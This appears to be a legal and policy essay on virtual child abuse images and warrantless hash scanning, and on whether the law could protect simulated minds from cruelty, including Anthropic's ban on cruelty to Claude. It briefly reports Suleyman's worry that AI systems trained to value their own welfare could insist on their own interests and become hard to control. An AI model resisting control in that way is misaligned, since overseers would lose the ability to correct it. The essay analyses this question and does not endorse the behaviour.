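In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated pictures that only appear to show a minor. A trade association for adult entertainment sued, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law. The ban went well beyond obscenity, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. The Court replied that *Ferber* was about how people made the material, and that nobody abuses a child to make a wholly virtual image.

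The government had four further arguments, and the Court rejected each of them.

| The government's argument | The Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Offenders could use virtual images to groom children | The state can't ban material for adults because a child might see it |
| Virtual images encourage people to commit abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection |
| Banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones | If the two were interchangeable, sellers would switch to the virtual ones and avoid the risk of abusing a child |
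| Police can't tell virtual images from real ones | The state can't suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech |

The answer about the market was the most speculative. It holds only if buyers don't care whether a real child was abused, and some may care very much. The answer about policing depended on the technology of the time. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that the government might one day have a compelling reason to ban some virtual images, if it could no longer prove that images of real children were real.

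The ruling didn't cover innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. The Court noted that these affect an actual child and are in that respect closer to the images in *Ferber*. This could matter for simulations, because if someone built a simulation of a neighbour's child and abused the simulation, the real child would have a complaint even if the simulation felt nothing.

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) describes two ways legislators tried to work around the ruling. First, they created an offence covering obscene depictions of minors "of any kind", including cartoons and sculptures, whether or not the child exists. Second, they let prosecutors rely on a picture's appearance if it looked just like a photograph of a real child, but the defendant could avoid conviction by showing that nobody had used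 a real child to make it.

Under the second approach, prosecutors would only have to show that a program behaved as if it were in pain, and its owner would then have to prove that it felt nothing. A person accused of possessing an AI-generated picture might still have records of how they made it, but the owner of a simulation would have no comparable proof.

A Senate committee wrote at the time that fully virtual images would remain too expensive to make for the foreseeable future. Hall and Carpenter point out that almost anyone online can now make them cheaply.

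### A laptop in Wisconsin

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account that had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Police traced it to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home with a warrant. The government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, on his own laptop to make realistic images of young children being abused (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). It accepts that none of the images in the charges shows an actual child.

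Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending such images to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. On 25 August 2026, a panel of three judges unanimously agreed with the trial judge.

The judges first considered whether *Stanley* applied. The government argued that it didn't, because Anderegg's computer had crossed state or national borders and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee, who wrote the opinion, rejected this argument because Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed a border too. The trial judge had warned that it would make *Stanley* "a dead letter". The government also claimed that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults. Lee answered that the ruling had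 depended on where the films were rather than what they showed.

The government argued that images like Anderegg's should lose that protection, as photographs of real children do under *Osborne*, repeating the arguments that had failed in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a stronger and more direct link between virtual images and child abuse, but the government didn't supply any.

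The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing abuse material had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside that offence. This doesn't show that the images caused the conduct, since the same sexual interest could explain both. In an earlier report, the Commission said most research didn't find that viewing abuse material led people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences.

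### What the judges left undecided

The appeals court didn't rule on the charges of producing the images, distributing them or sending them to a minor. The trial judge had refused to extend *Stanley* to production because *Stanley* concerned only possession (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*). Someone could therefore be convicted of producing images that they may legally possess.

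This gap matters a great deal for AI images because, while Stanley could have bought his films from someone else, a person who generates images at home is also their producer. Pfefferkorn concludes that such a person still risks prosecution, so the right to keep the images offers less protection than it first appears to. The same would be true of a simulation, since running one is closer to producing material than to possessing it.

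The ruling concerns Anderegg's circumstances and doesn't strike down the whole offence. In 2025 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reached a less protective result on somewhat different facts. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, Seaton challenged his conviction over obscene cartoons, and the court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the provision he was convicted under covers possession with intent to distribute. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to take the case.

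Lee also wrote a separate opinion, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He suggested that what Thomas had warned of may now be happening. Investigators now spend time looking for children who don't exist, and offenders can make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated.

He also raised an argument that the government hadn't made. Researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images leads people to seek out more real ones as training material, real children could be harmed, and the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply. The case contained too little evidence to settle this.

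In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, the child-protection group PACT similarly objects that AI-generated abuse material "is not created in a vacuum", because the models learn from existing images. This is a serious argument against training on abuse material, but a less convincing reason to punish everyone who possesses a generated picture, because a model may have learned about children and about adult pornography from separate pictures.

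Calvert (November 2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The usual 90-day period for asking the Court to review the judgment ended on 23 November, though the justices can extend it and a request for a rehearing can restart it.

The legal distinction between real and virtual images may make little difference to what companies report. In an earlier paper, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn predicted that online platforms would report both. A scanner could therefore send the police a picture that the owner has a constitutional right to keep at home.

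### How Britain bans images without a victim

In Britain, an image can be illegal even if it doesn't show a real child. Since 1994 the Protection of Children Act has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also makes it a crime to possess certain pornographic images of children that don't look like photographs, including cartoons. Neither law has an exception for the home like the one in *Stanley*, so in Britain prosecutors could have charged Anderegg with possession.

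The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in 2025, extends the ban to AI models built or adapted to create abuse images. Under the bill, making, possessing or supplying such a model is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers later proposed letting authorised testers, such as AI companies and child-protection charities, check whether ordinary models could produce abuse material.

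A country could treat cruel simulations the same way. It could ban programs that depict the torture of a lifelike person, on the ground that they are repellent or might encourage real cruelty. Police would at least know what to look for, and nobody would have to decide whether the simulated person felt anything.

But this kind of ban would often cover the wrong programs, such as a violent game in which nobody suffers, and miss a suffering being whose program displays nothing on the screen. Legislators could avoid some of this by banning software designed to create pain instead of software that depicts it, as the British bill bans models according to their purpose. They would still have to define what it means for a program to create pain.

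### If the simulation is itself the victim

The American rulings protect virtual images because no child was there to be hurt. If a simulated being can suffer, someone is there, and most of the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* then supports a ban:

1. *Stanley* protects private thoughts and private viewing from a state that wants to improve people's minds.
2. *Ferber* and *Osborne* allow a ban when the state is protecting someone else.
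3. *Ashcroft* protects virtual images because making them doesn't involve abusing anyone.
4. A being that suffers inside a program is someone else, and running the program is what hurts it.
5. So a state that banned the program would be protecting a victim, and *Ashcroft* would give the owner little help.

The case for intervening would in some ways be stronger than the case against Osborne. He had photographs of something that had already happened, and Ohio hoped that punishing buyers would prevent future abuse. Someone running a cruel simulation would be committing the abuse at that moment, in their own home, and no one reads *Stanley* as giving a parent the right to beat a child in private.

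White's point about circulation would also apply more literally to simulations. Sharing an abuse photograph makes an existing harm worse but doesn't repeat the assault. If someone shared a program containing a suffering mind, each person who ran it might cause the suffering again.

His judgement that abuse material has hardly any value is harder to apply to simulations. A scientist might simulate an injured brain to find a treatment, or a historian might simulate a war. Such simulations could do a lot of good but still hurt the beings inside them. The law on animal experiments may be a better guide than the law on abuse images, because it often permits some suffering for a good enough reason.

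Courts might not treat such a simulation as speech at all. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it covered far too much, including hunting videos, but animal cruelty itself stayed illegal. A film of a dogfight is usually easy to tell apart from the dogfight, but a simulation could be both a depiction and an act. The pictures on the owner's screen might be protected speech while the process that produced them was a crime.

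The fourth step is the weak one. In 2002 the argument was about whether virtual images might lead to the abuse of real children, and no one disputed that children could be victims. With a simulation, the argument would be about whether the program contained a victim at all. A judge who required more than "a remote connection" between pictures and abuse would probably not accept a theory of consciousness that half the experts reject. In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the program felt pain, which no one can currently do.

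A legislature could make the offence easier to prove by defining it by physical facts. For example, it could ban running a detailed copy of a human brain while activating the patterns that accompany severe pain in people. Prosecutors would have to prove that the owner ran the program and that the patterns occurred, but not that anyone felt pain. Legislators would make the judgement about suffering themselves, as they did when they decided which animals to protect from cruelty, and the law would cover only the programs they had thought of.

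The law has to grant some recognition of this kind before inspection begins. Without it, an inspector has no offence to look for, and the owner of a simulation can argue, as Stanley did, that the state has no business with what he does alone at home. A compulsory search would be hard to justify on behalf of a being that the law treats only as the owner's property.

### How far off recognition is

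The companies that build the most advanced AI systems disagree about whether their models' possible moral status deserves attention. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but it has banned extreme cruelty towards them as a precaution. A company can act on that uncertainty through its terms of service because the worst penalty is a closed account, but the uncertainty is a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

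Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), his reason is that models will become very hard to control if their developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. This second argument doesn't depend on the first, because a person could believe that AI systems suffer and still worry about training them to insist on their own interests.

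But Suleyman's concern is about what developers teach their models, and a law against cruelty would mainly restrict what owners do. Animals benefit from such laws without knowing about them. An AI system might well learn from its training text about a law that protected it, so the concern doesn't disappear altogether. Still, Suleyman's concern is a better argument against giving AI systems rights they can assert themselves than against forbidding people to torment them.

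Several American states have moved to deny AI legal personhood, which is the ability to hold rights and duties and to take part in lawsuits in one's own name. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, and Utah did in 2024. Some legislators worry, partly because companies already have legal personhood, that AI systems might acquire it too and that developers could then blame the software for harm they themselves had caused.

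A state could protect a digital mind despite these laws. Utah's law also denies personhood to animals, but Utah still punishes people who torture a dog. A prosecutor could likewise bring a case over the abuse of a digital mind, even though the victim would have no standing of its own.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further and would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law. If it passed, a prosecutor in Ohio couldn't call any AI system a victim, whatever scientists later found, until the legislature changed the law. The bill's supporters can reasonably say that no AI system has been shown to feel anything, but nobody has shown that AI systems can't feel, either. A court could revise its view in light of new evidence more easily than the legislature could change the statute.

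## When looking counts as a search, and when searching everyone is lawful

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. But the U.S. Supreme Court has held that a test isn't a search if it reveals only whether someone has contraband, meaning something that nobody may lawfully possess. Officers can therefore use such a test without a warrant or any suspicion. This rule is the best argument in American law for an automated inspector, which would report nothing about a law-abiding owner.

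### A powder test and a drug dog

The argument comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents, who tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Court held that this test wasn't a search because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. Congress had made private possession of cocaine illegal, so the owner had no legitimate interest in hiding it, and the agents would have learned nothing of interest from a negative result.

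*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a dog that sniffed a car during a traffic stop and led police to marijuana in the trunk. Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog a legal fiction and citing tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. The majority replied that a false alert doesn't itself reveal anything private. That is true, but a false alert leads officers to open the trunk, and doing so may reveal something private.

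In 1984, Justice William Brennan warned that if someone invented a device that could detect cocaine from outside a building, police could drive through a neighbourhood and check every house. The Supreme Court addressed part of this concern in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), holding that police conducted a search when they took a drug dog onto the porch of a house. But the majority relied on the officers' physical intrusion on the owner's property, so the ruling doesn't settle whether running the same test from the street would be a search.

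The doctrine also depends on what the law forbids. After Colorado legalised marijuana for adults, its supreme court held in 2019 that a sniff by a dog trained to detect marijuana was a search under the state constitution, because the dog might be alerting to something lawful.

### Why a fingerprint match is more like the dog

Hash matching is the closest digital equivalent of the drug-sniffing dog. A match shows that a file is probably a copy of a listed picture, and no match shows only that it probably isn't. The software processes the whole file, but it calculates a number without identifying what the picture shows. The comparison holds only if everything on the list is contraband, and the 2023 audit of NCMEC's list suggests that very nearly everything on it is.

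Even so, the police may have to search a computer to calculate the fingerprints. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that officers conducted a search when they ran a hash comparison on a man's entire hard drive without a warrant.

A classifier is much less like the dog because it has to estimate what an unfamiliar picture shows. It might flag a family's bath photo, or an AI-generated image that the owner has a constitutional right to keep at home, as in Anderegg's case. Either flag would reveal something private and lawful to the police. A grooming detector is even less like the dog because it has to interpret a conversation that is probably innocent.

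### When a company does the searching

American courts seldom have to decide whether hash matching is a search, because companies do the matching and the Fourth Amendment binds only the government and those acting for it. Defendants therefore try to show that NCMEC or the company was acting for the government.

Appeals courts disagree about whether NCMEC is part of the government. The Tenth Circuit treated it as governmental in 2016, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, who is now on the Supreme Court. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2021. Judge Frank Easterbrook (2026), in *United States v. Adam Blocker*, assumed for the Seventh Circuit that NCMEC is part of the government but didn't decide the point.

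Dropbox found abuse material in files that Blocker was sharing and sent it to NCMEC. He argued that Dropbox was working for the government, since it had promised to report such material and NCMEC had agreed to supply detection software in return. Easterbrook doubted this. FedEx routinely tells drug agents what it finds in parcels, and courts treat its searches as private. The law requires Dropbox to report abuse material but not to look for it, and Dropbox had a business reason to look, since customers might leave a service that distributed such images. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously reached a similar conclusion about Google Photos, according to Courthouse News Service's *Wisconsin Supreme Court OKs warrantless searches of potential child porn* (2026).

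Schaerr, Jaffe and Miller (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability, Inc*, argue that companies have little real choice about whether to search. A company that fails to report abuse material can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But these fines apply only to material the company has found, so it doesn't risk them by declining to look. The argument would be stronger if courts began to hold companies liable for abuse material they had failed to detect.

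Mandatory scanning would therefore be harder to defend in US courts than voluntary scanning. If Congress ordered companies to search everyone's files, the companies would probably become agents of the government, and defendants could object that the companies had searched without a warrant. Prosecutors would then need the contraband-only doctrine to argue that no search had taken place. That argument would be reasonable for hash matching but weak for classifiers.

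### Opening a file that nobody has viewed

*Jacobsen* also supports a separate rule, the private search doctrine. Police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go further without a warrant. The FedEx employees had seen the bags of powder, so the agents could look at them too. With a hash match, courts have to decide whether a computer's comparison is equivalent to someone having looked. Schaerr and colleagues describe a split between six courts:

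| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open a matched file that nobody at the company viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (2026) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (2026) | Yes |

*What Google Finds the Government Sees* (Independent Women, 2026) reports that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits reasoned that an officer who opens a matched file doesn't intrude any further on the owner's privacy, because the match already makes the contents "virtually certain".

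In Michael Gasper's case, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video he uploaded. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), NCMEC had matched it to visually similar files that its staff had already viewed and categorised. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the police could open the video. Courthouse News Service reported that Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed the evidence could be used but rejected the court's reasoning, because Snapchat can't learn from a match exactly what happens in a video.

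According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion, the trial judge considered MD5, the hashing method at issue, too insecure to rely on because different files can have the same fingerprint. This is a good reason to worry about deliberate forgery, but two different files are extremely unlikely to share a fingerprint by accident.

The Second Circuit pointed out in *United States v. Maher* that Google apparently doesn't keep the original image after adding its fingerprint to the list, so the company couldn't tell NCMEC what either that image or the matching file showed. The judges thought the match might well justify a warrant but couldn't replace one. According to Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet*, Google had matched 156 files in *Lowers*, and its employees had viewed only some of them.

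The courts that require a warrant have the better argument, because an officer who opens a matched file sees the child, the room and anything else in the picture. Police would have little reason to open the file if they learned nothing new from it.

A warrant also needn't delay an investigation much. Independent Women cites a study of 33,000 applications in Utah's electronic system, where judges spent a median of three minutes on each and approved 93% on first submission. But so short a review gives the suspect fairly modest protection. Maher and Lowers won their arguments about the warrant but couldn't keep the evidence out of court. The Second Circuit allowed it because the police had acted in good faith.

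Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court in April 2026 to take his case. The docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the request on 28 September.

### Whether accepting the terms is consent

Blocker lost on a different ground. Easterbrook held that Blocker had consented to the search. Dropbox's terms allowed it to check customers' files for illegal use and to disclose information for purposes such as preventing abuse of the service. With valid consent, even the police can search without a warrant or a good reason.

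Other courts had objected that terms like these allow a company to search but don't commit it to doing so. Easterbrook answered that permission to search counts even if nobody promises to use it. A driver who lets an officer open the trunk has consented to that search, even though the driver can still keep the neighbours out of the trunk. The Eleventh Circuit took a similar view of packages that carried a FedEx inspection notice. According to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, it held that people who send packages with such a warning can't reasonably expect the contents to stay private.

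The Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits have been less willing to treat a company's terms as a waiver. ZwillGen, another law firm, explains that under *Lowers* the broad access customers give a company does not extend to the police. Easterbrook cites a 2025 article by the law professor Orin Kerr for the cases it collects, but Kerr thinks courts that rely on terms of service in this way are mistaken. In an abstract published by Reason, he argues that Fourth Amendment rights are held against the government, so a contract between two private parties can't define them.

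Ifrah Law's *Conviction by Clickwrap* objects that civil courts examine online agreements much more closely. They may consider whether a link to the terms was underlined and in a different colour, or only underlined. It would be odd if courts took more care over a customer's refund than over a prison sentence, which in Blocker's case was ten years.

Blocker's case was also easier than Maher's or Lowers's, because the FBI obtained a warrant before it searched his computers and storage. He was mainly challenging Dropbox's own search. His agreement with Dropbox is a sensible reason to allow that search, but a weaker reason to let police open files that nobody at the company has viewed.

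Easterbrook's reasoning could also apply to scanning on devices. A phone maker could add scanning to its terms and treat every customer who accepted them as having consented. Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but Blocker didn't argue that Dropbox's terms were unfair.

### What *Chatrie* changed

Eight weeks after the Dropbox ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which strengthened protection for data held by technology companies. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google hand over location records for every phone near the bank. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the records was a search, even though police took only two hours of data on Okello Chatrie and Google was storing it.

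Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority in *Chatrie* that people reasonably regard their emails and photos as their own even when Google stores them. This makes it harder for prosecutors to argue that a customer gives up all protection by uploading a picture. But the majority didn't address private searches or consent through terms of service, so the disputes over matched files and Dropbox's terms remain unresolved.

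Kagan wrote, "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds." That is still compatible with the contraband-only doctrine, because *Jacobsen* depends on what a test is *able* to find, which the police know before they use it.

Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would give people stronger protection based on property. In his view, the location history belonged to Chatrie, and the government searched it by making Google look through it. By that reasoning, a compulsory hash scan of everyone's stored photos would seem to be a search, however little it revealed. No other justice joined his opinion.

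The Court also left open whether a warrant can lawfully cover everyone near a crime. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held the later stages of this search unlawful because the warrant let police choose whose data to examine further.

### Europe starts from the intrusion

European courts are much more willing to accept that checking someone's data interferes with their rights. They then ask whether the interference has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court applied this approach to police cameras that compared passing number plates with a wanted list. It held that the check interfered with every driver's rights, even if the system found no match and immediately deleted the number. The police could still use such cameras, but only for sufficiently serious reasons. By the same logic, a scanner that reveals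 only contraband still interferes with the rights of everyone it checks, and that interference must be justified.

In April 2023, the Council Legal Service, which advises the EU's national governments, saw a serious risk that the Commission's proposed detection orders would destroy the "essence" of the right to privacy, because they would allow general access to the content of people's messages. EU law forbids any measure from destroying the essence of a fundamental right, however good its purpose. The lawyers also doubted that the orders were proportionate, since a company would have to screen users without even an indirect connection to a crime.

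The lawyers relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which had allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only under strict conditions, including a serious threat to national security. The content of a message is usually more revealing than a record of who sent it, and the court doesn't treat even very serious crimes as threats to national security. The opinion is non-binding legal advice, but it is awkward for governments that want broad scanning because it came from their own lawyers.

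The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled on encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of several terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't comply without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that the legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because it would affect all users, including people who posed no threat.

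This is a strong precedent against ordering a company to abandon encryption, but it applies less clearly to client-side scanning, which supporters say leaves the encryption intact. European law also allows some surveillance without suspicion. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong enough safeguards, though it found Britain's inadequate.

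A third ruling is closer to the inspection of private computers. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a state law that let an intelligence agency secretly break into people's computers over the internet. The court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems. A computer can contain enough to build a profile of its owner's personality, and an intruder who gets in has passed the main technical barrier to spying on everything else. The court would allow secret access only with factual evidence of a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as a person's life, body or freedom. In general, a judge would also have to approve the access beforehand.

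### The automated inspector in America

An American court could not treat the inspector as a contraband test today. No law forbids simulated suffering, so finding it in someone's simulation would reveal lawful activity.

A ban would also have to cover everything the inspector reports. If legislators outlawed cruel simulations but allowed some painful ones for medical research, an inspector that reported all suffering could reveal lawful activity, as the Colorado dog's alerts could.

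The inspector's reliability would be harder to establish than a drug dog's. Officers who open a trunk after an alert can see whether it contains drugs, so a handler can record how often the dog is right. The inspector would have no such record, and a judge would have no good reason to believe that it detected only what is illegal.

Even a reliable inspector would examine everything on the computer, whereas the dog only smells the air around a closed trunk. Going through every drawer in a house would be a search even if the police officer reported only cocaine. The inspector's supporters would have to persuade judges that a machine's examination doesn't count as a search until a person learns the result. This would be harder for a computer at home, where *Jardines* gives the owner additional protection.

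Rented computers would be easier to inspect. If a hosting company decided on its own to look for programs that suffer, this would probably count as a private search, and under Easterbrook's approach customers would have consented by accepting the company's terms. But if the government ordered the company to look, the Fourth Amendment would probably apply.

The police could also seek a warrant for a particular computer if they could show a fair probability that it contained evidence of a crime. A warrant for every large computer in a data centre would be much harder to justify, because it would include machines that nobody had reason to think contained such evidence.

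### The automated inspector in Europe

In Europe, the objection to searching everyone would remain even if the inspector were perfect and the law clearly banned simulated suffering. Under the number-plate ruling, the inspection would interfere with the rights of every owner it cleared. Under the 2008 ruling, the intrusion would begin when the inspector entered the computer, so discarding the inspector's memories afterwards would not undo it.

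European judges consider how serious an intrusion is, so it would still help that an inspection program which reports a single verdict and deletes everything else is less intrusive than an officer who copies the whole disk. This could help to justify inspecting one suspect's computer with a judge's approval, but probably not inspecting every computer in the country.

Even the targeted inspection would be hard to justify under German law, because the 2008 judgment permits secret access to protect a person's life, body or freedom, and a digital mind is not yet a person in law. Legislators would probably have to recognise the interests of digital minds before a court would let the state enter someone's computer to protect one.

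## Whether scanning reaches those who hide, and where control is possible

A court asking whether scanning is proportionate has to weigh the intrusion against the results. Most of the evidence on results is counts of reports, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how many children get help.

### What the report totals count

NCMEC's tipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 21.3 million in 2025. Part of that fall came from NCMEC asking social media companies to "bundle" related reports, so that one viral video would no longer produce many separate ones. According to the NZ Herald, NCMEC then unbundled the 2024 reports to compare them fairly with 2023, and still found a drop from 36.2 million incidents to 29.2 million. The 2025 figure counts reports as companies submitted them, so it doesn't show whether incidents fell further.

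Meta accounted for 6.9 million of the 7 million missing incidents, IBTimes UK reports. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the "likeliest factor" was the end-to-end encryption that Facebook began to introduce in December 2023. That seems right, since almost the whole drop came from the one company that had just made such a change.

The European figures are harder to explain. The European Commission gives these totals for NCMEC reports concerning the EU:

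| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, videos and other files | 5.24 million | 3.44 million | 2.65 million |
| Grooming reports | 7,691 | 32,303 | 106,069 |

The number of files fell by 34% between 2022 and 2023, before Meta's change could have had much effect, and by another 23% the year after. So encryption can't explain the whole decline. Some of it may have happened because companies checked less. Microsoft, for example, identified less abuse material worldwide in 2024 than in 2023 because it processed fewer items.

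Grooming reports rose almost fourteenfold over the same two years. An American law passed in 2024 required companies to report online enticement, which explains some of the later growth but not the fourfold rise the year before. Companies may have looked harder, or more adults may have approached children, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

Many reports are also of little use to the police. In 2025, Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in training data, none of which included information that could lead to an offender or a victim. NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million reports that year as "informational", meaning that the company had sent too little information or that the picture was viral and already known. But NCMEC also alerted the police to over 53,000 urgent reports, about one report in 400, some of which involved a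 child in immediate danger.

### Two gaps in the law

Companies in the EU have twice lost their legal basis for scanning private messages, which gives a rough test of what scanning contributes. The first gap ran from December 2020 until a temporary exemption took effect the following summer. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a few months, so some companies must have stopped scanning or cut back sharply.

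This is good evidence that scanning produces a large share of reports. The share could be higher than 58%, because a company that kept scanning would have kept reporting.

The second gap lasted from 3 April 2026 until late July, after Parliament and the governments failed to agree on an extension. This time some large companies openly kept scanning. NCMEC condemned the lapse and welcomed the exemption's return, but neither notice includes figures for the gap. NCMEC publishes its data by half-year, so its totals will understate any drop. If European reports had fallen by 58% from April to June after three normal months, the half-year total would be only 29% lower. Even a small drop wouldn't show that scanning is useless, because the companies that kept scanning may send most of the reports.

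### Rescues and convictions

Britain has some of the best figures on what industry reports lead to. Police there made thousands of arrests and made thousands of children safer after such reports in 2021, but Levy and Robinson couldn't trace individual reports to convictions.

The EU has tried to collect such figures. The exemption requires governments to supply statistics, and the European Commission reports how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. But many governments sent their data late, and some sent only part of it or none before publication. Patrick Breyer complains that the Commission still can't link scanning to convictions. This gap isn't evidence that no link exists, because a conviction may come years after the report that started the case, and police often have several sources for one arrest.

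NCMEC gives no overall total of rescues or convictions for 2025, but it does record some outcomes. It sent more than 172,000 notices asking companies to remove material, and removal took 2.6 days on average. More than 800 enticement reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Some of these cases may have begun with a complaint from the child or a parent, and the total doesn't separate those from cases that software found.

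According to a court filing quoted by IBTimes UK, Meta estimated in an internal document that it would have been unable to alert police on its own initiative in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 cases of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). These numbers are far smaller than 6.9 million incidents, but they count different things, so one should not be divided by the other. Still, 600 cases of child exploitation is a more useful figure for a legislator than several million reports.

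A better study would take a random sample of reports and follow each one until the police closed the case. Researchers could also check whether European police identified fewer children in the year or two after the first gap than they otherwise would have.

Determined offenders can evade detection, so scanning mainly catches people who are careless, new to offending or unaware of the scanning. There seem to be a great many of them. The Facebook figures are consistent with this. Most of the users behind the missing incidents probably never tried to hide, and kept using the same app after Meta encrypted it.

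### A rule against cruelty to Claude

Scanning on servers works because a company can see what its customers do and can close their accounts. A developer can do the same when its AI model runs on its own computers. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. The ban took effect on 12 November.

The rule appears in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* alongside bans on harassing people, promoting self-harm and glorifying animal cruelty. It covers everyone who submits anything to Claude, whether they use the apps, build on the model, reach it through a cloud provider, or use another company's product that contains it.

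CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as also limiting the ban to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research are exempt.

Anthropic still enforces the ban mainly by letting Claude end conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 first received that ability in August 2025. The models were to use it only as a last resort, after refusing and trying to redirect the user several times, and not at all if the user seemed at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that Anthropic has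 published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

The penalty is mild, because the user can immediately start a new chat. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning people for cruelty. But its general terms let Anthropic warn users it suspects of any violation, or slow, limit or end their access. Anthropic can do this on a large scale. It banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), though that total covers every kind of violation and predates the rule on cruelty.

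Anthropic is unsure whether its models can be harmed at all, and the rule is workable partly because it avoids that question. It forbids a kind of behaviour, so Claude or a reviewer has to judge whether someone is being cruel for no reason, which is much easier than judging whether a program is in pain. If they judge wrongly, the user loses one conversation.

The rule covers only cruelty, so nobody would be breaking it if a model suffered while sorting invoices. An experimenter who caused real distress could claim the research exemption. A developer who builds on Claude may not have an app where the model can end the chat, so Anthropic would have to rely on its general powers over the account.

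When Anthropic detects child abuse material, it reports the material to the authorities. Its policy contains no similar commitment for cruelty to a model, and no authority would take such a report.

### Models that nobody hosts

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home escapes all of this. The developer can put a rule in the licence but won't know if the owner breaks it. The developer can also train the model to object or end the conversation, but the owner controls the software and can restart it.

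Steven Anderegg's case shows how such an owner might be discovered. Police learned of the images he allegedly made on his own laptop only because some had apparently been sent over Instagram. People who torment a digital mind might likewise boast about it or share recordings. Those who keep quiet would leave little trace, and someone who enjoys cruelty for its own sake has less reason to share it than someone who wants to trade pictures.

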